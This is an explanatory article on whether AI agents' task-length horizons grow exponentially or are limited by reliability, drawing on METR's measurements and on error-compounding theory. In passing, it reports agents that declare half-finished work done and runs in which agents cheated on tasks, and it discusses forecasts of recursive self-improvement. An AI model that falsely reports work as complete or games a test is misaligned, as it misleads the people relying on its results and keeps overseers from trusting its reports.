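# Is the growth of AI agents' capability exponential, or limited by reliability on long tasks?

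## The question and what each answer predicts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it act. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent stops or runs out of time. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two harnesses.

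AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that the best recent models can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

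Agents still fail often, and more often as tasks get longer. Based on the growth in capability so far, some forecasters expect agents to take on projects lasting several years. Critics expect these failures to hold agents back on real work, whatever the trend on tests.

### Self-contained tasks and extended work

Most of the measurements use self-contained tasks, which have a fixed start, a clear end and a score that anyone can check. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the agent receives data files in one format and samples of the desired output, then has to work out the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them. This took human professionals 56 minutes. Other tasks in the collection range from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster (8 hours).

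Success is less clearly defined for extended autonomous work. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application like Slack. No single test settles whether such an application is finished or good. Success in ordinary jobs is even less clearly defined. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

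### The basic terms

The 30 hours in Anthropic's example are the time the agent ran, whereas a time horizon is measured in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. That rate is 50% here unless another figure is given. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of the time. The human expert is new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to a long-serving employee. METR researcher David Rein told Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that human time is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task requires, apart from the expertise it demands.

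Each horizon comes from a success curve, which plots one agent's probability of completing a task against the time the task takes a human. The probability falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that accompanied the 2025 paper, reported that models of that time completed almost 100% of tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of tasks over about four hours. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times shorter.

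METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It explains that a sound estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil it. For example, if one task in a hundred is broken, a perfect agent scores 99%.

Reliability means how consistently an agent succeeds, both over repeated runs of one task and across different tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore reflects a mixture of easy, impossible and uncertain tasks more than an even chance of success on each task.

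Hazard is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If 10 of 100 attempts at a long task fail in the first hour's worth of work, and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second, the hazard is 10% per hour in both hours. A pass-or-fail score does not show where an attempt failed, so researchers usually have to infer the hazard from how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

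Doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best time horizon to double. One doubling can be harder than another. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### Two exponentials

The word "exponential" turns up in this debate for two different curves. One is growth over calendar time. If the best horizon today is H₀ and the doubling time is d, then after a time t the horizon is

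H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The other is decline with task length, for one agent on one day. In the simplest case, where the hazard is constant, the probability of completing a task of length L is

S = 2^(−L/H),

so that success halves with every further stretch of length H.

The two formulas can both be true. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours completes a 16-hour task 25% of the time and a 40-hour task 3% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, a year later the best agent has a horizon of 64 hours and completes the 40-hour task 65% of the time. Its success still falls exponentially with task length, to 25% at 128 hours and 3% at 320 hours.

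The 99% horizon in this example is 7 minutes for the earlier agent and 56 minutes for the later one. A manager who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can therefore give the later agent only tasks shorter than an hour, even though its 50% horizon is 64 hours. The manager can fairly call the agent limited by reliability while a forecaster who plots the 50% horizons fairly calls their growth exponential. Measured success curves are less regular than this one. The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it was about a fifth. Both descriptions can still be true whatever the exact shape of the curve.

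The open question is therefore how the success curve changes from one generation of agents to the next, and whether success on real work changes with it.

### Four accounts

It helps to picture the success curve with task length on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right doubles the length.

If growth is steadily exponential, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same time, and horizons at higher success rates are shorter by a constant factor. METR expects roughly this pattern because the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, but nobody has measured the trend at higher rates well. If the pattern holds, a shortfall by any constant factor amounts to a delay. For example, an agent whose horizon is 100 times shorter on real work than on tests is about seven doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace.

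The reliability-lag account predicts that the middle of the curve will move quickly while the part near 100% moves slowly, making the curve flatter. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objected in May 2026 that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all, and that no data exist at 95% or 99%. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, describe agents that lose track of earlier decisions or declare half-finished work done, and consider such failures the main obstacle to lasting use in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses company records to estimate that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than an extrapolation from benchmarks gives. A gap of that size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half only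 if it stayed constant, and Naam argues that it is widening. On METR's own tasks, however, the 80% horizon has so far kept pace with the 50% horizon, so the case for a reliability lag has to rest on stricter success rates or on work unlike those tasks.

The ceiling account predicts that growth will slow and then flatten, for either of two reasons. Some source of error may stop shrinking. If one kind of failure has a 1% chance of occurring in each hour of task length and no new model removes it, the 50% horizon can never pass about 69 hours, even if every other error disappears. Or a method of improvement may run out. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow, but not stop, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes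 up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer can raise that share from small to large only once. When METR last explained its choice of curve, it had seen no sign of slowing, but it noted that a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first.

In the superexponential account, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Rodriguez describes a mechanism in which agents take over part of the work of building the next model, which then arrives sooner and does more of the work, so the model after that arrives sooner still. The main recent evidence is METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about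 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses. Even if the finding is correct, the superexponential account requires the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling only makes the exponential steeper.

Mixtures are possible. AI-assisted research could shorten the doubling time of the 50% horizon while the 99% horizon lags further and further behind.

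The table shows what each account predicts for the two years from November 2026, starting from a 50% horizon of one work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Two figures depend on assumptions chosen for illustration. In the reliability-lag row, the 99% horizon takes twice as long to double, and in the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Account | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on real work |
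|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Grows about 100-fold, to some two work years | Grows about 100-fold from a much lower start | Follows test results after a constant delay |
| Reliability-lag | Grows about 100-fold | Grows about 10-fold | Improves slowly; the gap to test results widens |
| Ceiling | Grows at first, then flattens well short of 100-fold | Flattens too, at a far shorter length | Levels off, with failures on long work that new models do not cure |
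| Superexponential | Grows about 1,000-fold, to some twenty work years | Speeds up in the same way if the curve keeps its shape | Follows test results after a delay that keeps shrinking |

The steady exponential account and the reliability-lag account predict the same growth in the 50% horizon, the figure that most charts show. Only the quantities in the two right-hand columns can distinguish the two accounts, and researchers have measured those least.

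### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of automated work depend heavily on which account they assume. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted a horizon of one work month between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of one work week in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach one work month in the summer of 2027. Such forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering over the whole year already felt much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

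A one-month horizon at 50% success would not settle how much work employers could hand over to agents. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if a test can easily reject bad results, though retrying doesn't help on tasks it fails every time. Horizons at higher success rates matter more when mistakes stay hidden or do lasting damage. Under the table's assumptions, two of the accounts differ by a factor of ten on those horizons within two years.

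The question matters even more for AI research done by AI, because its results feed back into the growth rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi interprets METR's Anthropic findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. That is the point at which AI systems drive the development of their successors. How far this feedback goes depends on how much of the research agents can finish without people to catch their errors, and OpenAI's own reports support both sides. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a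 few days. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that its agents had succeeded in October on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

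## Theory: from errors per step to length of task

A little algebra connects how often an agent makes mistakes to how long a task it can finish. The starting picture is deliberately crude. A task consists of n steps, the agent fails each step with the same probability e, failures at different steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability

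S = (1 − e)^n.

This is the constant-hazard curve from the previous section, with steps in place of human time. Setting S equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the approximation holds when e is small. If e is 1%, the agent completes tasks of 69 steps half the time, tasks of 22 steps 80% of the time, and tasks of one step 99% of the time. Reducing e to 0.1% raises the 50% horizon to 693 steps. The formula does not specify how much human work a step represents. If a step takes a human five minutes, 69 steps take just under six hours.

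### Small gains and long horizons

If developers halve e at regular intervals, starting from 1%, the 50% horizon doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138, 277, 554, 1,109 and 2,218. Over the same six generations, the success rate on a fixed task of 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 97%. The same agents therefore appear to improve exponentially when measured by horizon, but more and more slowly when measured by success rate on the fixed task.

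Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a workshop paper from MIT, build a general argument on this contrast. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours of work and wants each stretch to be correct. No agent can be more than 100% correct, so for this engineer a cheap model eventually becomes nearly as good as the most expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting from every improvement. They conclude that any bounded score must eventually show cheap and expensive models converging, while an unbounded measure such as the time horizon can show the leaders pulling further ahead indefinitely.

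The paper also suggests why e might halve on a regular schedule. Error typically falls as a power of training compute, which developers have increased exponentially. Error therefore falls exponentially over time, and because the horizon is roughly proportional to 1/e, it rises exponentially.

This mechanism alone does not fit the recent pace. By the paper's estimate, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law, a fitted formula for how prediction error falls as models and training data grow. For the horizon to double every 3.6 months, compute would then have to grow about three-million-fold a year. Actual growth is far slower, even counting better algorithms as extra compute. Either most of the recent fall in agents' errors has other causes, such as reinforcement learning and harnesses that test an agent's work, or the error in predicting text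 is a poor measure of an agent's error per step.

### A floor under the error rate

Fogelson and colleagues assume that the error training can't remove is negligible. If it isn't, the forecast is very different. In the right half of the table, 0.1 percentage points of the error per step are permanent and the other 0.9 points halve each period.

| Period | Error per step, no floor | 50% horizon (steps) | Error per step, 0.1% floor | 50% horizon (steps) |
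|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 138 | 0.55% | 126 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 277 | 0.325% | 213 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 554 | 0.213% | 326 |
| 4 | 0.063% | 1,109 | 0.156% | 443 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 2,218 | 0.128% | 541 |

With the floor, the horizon never passes 693 steps. After one period the two series differ by only 9%, a gap that measurement error would easily hide. An analyst who knew only the first three values of the series with the floor could reasonably report a doubling every 1.2 periods. That trend, extended to period 5, gives about 1,150 steps, more than twice the actual value in that series.

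For small error rates, the series with the floor follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon grows 10% more slowly than it would without a floor, and at half the ceiling it grows half as fast. The slowdown is therefore easy to see only near the ceiling, and nobody knows in advance where the ceiling is. Attempts to fit S-curves to real horizons have the same problem.

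A floor of this kind limits every horizon, as in the ceiling account. The 80% horizon in the example can never pass 223 steps, and the 99% horizon can never pass 10. Permanent failures unrelated to task length can rule out some horizons while others keep growing. Suppose 2% of tasks, short or long, contain an instruction that the agent always misreads. Its success rate can then never exceed 98%, so it has no 99% horizon, yet its 50% horizon keeps doubling as long as e keeps halving. This is an extreme version of the reliability lag.

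### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is an argument by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, that autoregressive language models are doomed in the long run. Autoregressive models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of staying inside that set shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. His slides for a seminar at New York University gave the same formula, (1 − e)^n, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His remedy is a system that plans its whole answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

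If the assumptions hold, even low error rates limit length severely. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% halves it about every 700. To produce a correct answer of 10,000 tokens half the time, a model would need an error rate below 0.007%. Models do write coherent documents of that length, so either their errors are that rare or most of them are not fatal.

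*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post from the GPT-4 era that disputes the argument, reproduces one defender's explanation of why a single error should be fatal. The defender argues that a model trained to imitate human text has seen few examples of its own mistakes followed by a correction. If it writes in a chess analysis that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board, the model continues as though the statement were true, and each further sentence takes it further from its training data. The same defender had GPT-4 play a chess engine. GPT-4 made legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, then lost track of the position and proposed three illegal moves.

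*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a real language model has a slight chance of error at each step, and that the common defence of these models, that a sufficiently large one can represent any pattern of text token by token, concerns what a perfect model could express. However, the paper's formal version of the argument assumes exactly one correct response, and few real tasks are so strict.

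LeCun's defender also says that halving the error rate, a great achievement, "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Fogelson and colleagues use the same fact to explain exponential growth. The formula rules out long tasks for a model whose error rate stays fixed, but it doesn't limit how far later models can lower that rate. LeCun can therefore infer a ceiling from compounding errors only if he also assumes that e stops falling.

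### Catching and repairing errors

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. Miranda points out that the argument also assumes that e is constant along the whole output and that the model never recovers from an error. Most replies dispute the last assumption.

In the discussion under *Contra LeCun*, one reply notes that models which reason in writing before they answer sometimes reach a wrong result and then correct it. The chance of a wrong answer can therefore fall after it has risen, contrary to LeCun's argument. LeCun's defender then argues instead that if a model's predictions differ at all from the human pattern, the probability that a human would have produced its exact text shrinks exponentially with length. That is true, but it is also true of any two people who write slightly differently, and the post's author answers that the text only has to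 make sense.

Repair is easy to add to the formula. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, the error rate that matters is e(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

n ≈ −ln q / (e(1 − r)).

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% horizon of 693 steps, the same as an agent that errs one-tenth as often and repairs nothing. Raising the repair rate r from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially even if the agent's error rate per step stays the same, provided that the share of errors it fails to repair keeps halving.

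Undetectable errors and the checker's own mistakes limit how far repair can extend the horizon. If the agent cannot detect 2% of its errors, then at e = 1% the horizon cannot exceed about 3,500 steps, however good the checking becomes. A checker that repairs 90% of errors gives a horizon of 693 steps, but this falls to about 350 if the checker also spoils one correct step in a thousand.

Miranda proposes a more radical alternative, a model with two states. At each step, an agent that is on track may go off it, and an agent that is off track may return to it. If these chances are 1% and 10%, the probability of being on track settles at 10/11, or about 91%, and stays there however long the task is. The agent can therefore achieve 50% or even 90% success on tasks of any length, but 99% success only on tasks of one step. Miranda suggests testing whether this model fits success rates better than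 (1 − e)^n when a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, examines the work during the task.

The two-state model assumes that every error can be corrected, which is too optimistic for agents that can delete files or send emails. If some errors are irreversible, the probability of success again declines as tasks get longer, at a rate that depends mostly on those errors. For an agent with good checking, the frequency of irreversible mistakes may therefore predict its horizon much better than the overall frequency of mistakes.

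### Unequal steps and unequal tasks

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every step carries equal weight. They draw on studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context or change the outcome. Local grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. Their formula gives the two groups separate error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

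where k is the number of key tokens. Take 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere. The chance of a correct result is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 had a 1% error rate.

This is a big improvement, but the decline is still exponential as long as k stays at 9% of the length. It stops being exponential only if longer outputs contain proportionally fewer key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that they do, and that k may even stop growing, reasoning that a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that no one has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. The hypothesis is also less plausible for agents' work than for prose, since a week-long project probably requires many more decisions than an hour-long one.

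If the number of critical steps grows only as the square root of task length, halving the error rate quadruples the horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio is about a fifth, which is between that tenth and the third expected with equal steps.

Differences between tasks can produce the same flattening. Suppose an agent fails 0.2% of steps on half its tasks and 1.8% on the other half, which still averages 1%. Its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 96 because it often completes long tasks in the easier half, but its 80% horizon rises only from 22 to 24. GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length suggest that real tasks vary at least this much. Tasks that suit an agent can therefore lengthen its 50% horizon while adding little to its horizon at stricter success rates.

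Errors also cluster within a single attempt. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that most errors have no consequences, but one at a key point commits the model to a wrong approach, which its later steps then follow. Ten errors in one attempt do less harm than one error in each of ten attempts, so for a given average error rate, clustering makes success on long tasks more likely than the simple formula predicts.

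Clustered errors are harder to find, because a fluent continuation of a wrong decision shows no inconsistency. A fresh attempt may help. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points by sampling several answers and taking the majority. Voting works when the attempts go wrong in different places, but not when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt goes wrong in the same way. Such errors may set a floor on the error rate, at least until a new model or a search supplies the missing fact.

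### Where a permanent floor could come from

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers the most explicit theoretical case for permanent errors. It rests on how much the request reveals about the desired output. For a request X and a correct output Y, Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of this uncertainty that the request removes. If R* is 1, the request fully determines the output. If R* is lower, the request lacks some of the information needed, and a larger or better-trained model cannot recover it, because processing a message cannot add information to it.

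Majumdar divides the shortfall into a resolvable part and a subjective part. If a coding request omits a company's conventions, the agent can resolve the shortfall by reading the codebase or asking a question. The shortfall in a request for a moving poem is subjective, because what counts as moving depends on the reader and has no fixed value. A proof, or a program with a complete specification, has neither kind of shortfall.

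As support, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores. Those scores are nearly perfect in mathematics, where exact checking is possible, but much lower on most writing benchmarks. The pattern fits the theory, though inconsistent graders would also lower the writing scores.

R* measures information, not success rate. Many different programs may pass the same tests, and Majumdar accepts that they should count as equivalent. The more outputs a user would accept, the less the ceiling constrains an agent. The paper also does not show that errors per step have a floor on ordinary agent tasks. Its theorem on long outputs assumes a minimum error at every step and derives the exponential decline from that. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a floor where a test can decide success, though it makes one likely where success is a matter of taste.

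The same division applies to checking. Majumdar proves that a checker that periodically inspects the work and corrects errors slows the decline, provided that it never makes the work worse. An error in code usually violates a nearby constraint, such as a type or a matching bracket, so a checker can find it early. Checking the first half of a poem can't establish whether the poem is good, because that depends partly on lines the model hasn't written yet. Self-contained tasks with automatic scoring are mostly like code in this respect. If floors exist in jobs with shifting goals and disputed standards, tests built from self-contained tasks would be unlikely to reveal them.

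### What "exponential" can mean without a scale of capability

These formulas concern error rates and task lengths, but many people want to know whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this question currently has no answer. A growth rate requires a scale with equal units, on which one more point always means the same improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same warming. Benchmarks show at most which model is better. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test probably knows more mathematics than someone who scores 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better at it.

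The time horizon seems to escape this objection, because minutes are equal units and have a true zero. Lewis answers that METR's horizons are close to being the plain score in another form. On METR's task suite, every additional 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes an exponential rise in the horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from about 50 benchmarks, rises roughly linearly, and Lewis regards its chart and METR's as showing the same trend on different scales.

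He attributes the stretching to the time people need for a task, which rises very steeply with its difficulty. A child who has to work out a multiplication needs somewhat longer than an adult who knows the table, but an ordinary adult might need weeks of study to answer a question that takes a doctoral student an afternoon. Few would say that the student is hundreds of times more capable. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then AI that progresses evenly through levels of difficulty will show exponential growth in its time horizon.

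Lewis then considers what would follow from the opposite view, that minutes of horizon are units of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On this view, that single version change would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in computing. Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and the estimates are very uncertain at that length. The example counts against reading the horizon as an amount of intelligence, but not against using it to measure task length, because any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its entire previous total.

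The step model also supports one of Lewis's more specific doubts. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, and its longer ones are chains of actions. A small improvement on single actions produces a much larger improvement on chains, as the series for 100-step tasks showed. Progress could therefore have appeared to accelerate when the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones around 2024, even if the models kept improving as they had before. Lewis offers this only as a possible explanation.

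Even if Lewis is right, "exponential" is still useful when it describes a specific quantity. For example, it is a factual claim that the 50% horizon on a given set of tasks doubles every few months, and a forecast based on it can turn out to be wrong. Lewis recommends arguing in specifics, and considers economic measures the least bad summary because people care directly about money and jobs. An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also recommends tracking concrete milestones.

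Dates are particularly useful here because they do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose agents first complete one-day tasks of some kind half the time in January, and 80% of the time in September. The delay is eight months whether the tasks are measured in minutes, steps or levels of difficulty. The steady exponential account predicts that this delay will be about the same for one-week and one-month tasks, while the reliability-lag account predicts that it will grow with task length. The ceiling account predicts that agents will never reach 80% on some tasks.

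## Trends measured on timed task suites

The best-known time horizons come from METR, which fits a success curve for each model and plots the resulting horizons against the models' release dates. The slope of the line through these points gives the doubling time.

### From task times to a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems. The team wrote another 66, which are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

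A program scores every task. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and times them. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558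 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about 51%, so an agent's 50% success rate should not be compared with a human rate of 100%.

Each agent attempted each task eight times in the 2025 paper, and METR's current practice is six attempts. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human-level performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of its token budget.

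METR then fits a falling logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 1/2 for any β.

Invented numbers show how the fit works. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of six lengths, six times each.

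| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 51 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 39 | 65% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 21 | 35% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 9 | 15% | 15% |
| 64 hours | 3 | 5% | 5% |

The values of h and β that make these results most probable are h = 2 hours and β = 0.85. No task in the example takes two hours, but the agent's two-hour horizon is well supported because the example includes plenty of results for both shorter and longer tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 23 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's real data.

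The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over time, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. Suppose four models, released six months apart, have horizons of 15, 42, 85 and 120 minutes. Measured in doublings from the first model, these are about 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The best straight line rises by one doubling every six months. This doubling time is an average over the whole period, so it does not show that the last model gained only half a doubling.

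### The 2025 trend

Kwa and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the earliest, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. On the fitted trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or grew about 3.4-fold a year. Most reports quote the doubling time as seven months.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks and the runs 10,000 times and repeating the fit each time. This gave a range of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. Individual models' horizons were much less certain, but their errors tended to go in the same direction. If a suite happens to contain tasks that suit AI agents, every model's horizon comes out too long and the slope barely changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon.

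"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also compares samples of failed runs from two models. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Although the counts are not strictly comparable because o1's failures came from harder tasks, they suggest that part of the growth in time horizons came from better recovery after mistakes, which the step model treats as a rising repair rate.

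The paper already contained signs of faster growth. The time horizon of o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. But only seven leading models were from 2024 and 2025, too few to estimate a new trend confidently.

### A larger suite and a steeper line

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite, TH1.0, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. This table shows some of them, with confidence intervals in brackets.

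| Model | Horizon on TH1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Each model's new value lies within its old interval, so the change for any one model is unremarkable. But older models' horizons became shorter and newer models' became longer, which makes the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

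On the 2024 figures, annual growth rises from about 10-fold to about 17-fold, or from about 100-fold to about 300-fold over two years. Most of the models were the same in both estimates, and much of the change came from the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends more on the task suite than the 2025 analysis suggested. Randomly resampling tasks from one suite does not show how the estimate would change with a suite assembled by different criteria.

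The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weak evidence that the long-run trend is stable, because METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old values instead.

METR also changed its evaluation software at the same time. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, each of the three models tested with both systems had nearly the same horizon with either one. The software change therefore explains only a small part of the steeper line. But a small lead on METR's chart means little, since one model's horizon differed by a third between the two systems.

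On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its regularisation too strong. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the fitting program from drawing extreme curves from thin evidence, and here it flattens the curve. For an agent that completes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. The correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293, and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, from about 14 and a half hours to about 12. The mistake had lengthened the newest horizons most, so it also made recent growth look somewhat faster than it was.

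### When agents outgrow the tasks

An agent's time horizon can be measured well only if the agent often fails at tasks longer than that horizon. But by early 2026, the best agents completed most of the suite. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it needed to build new ones.

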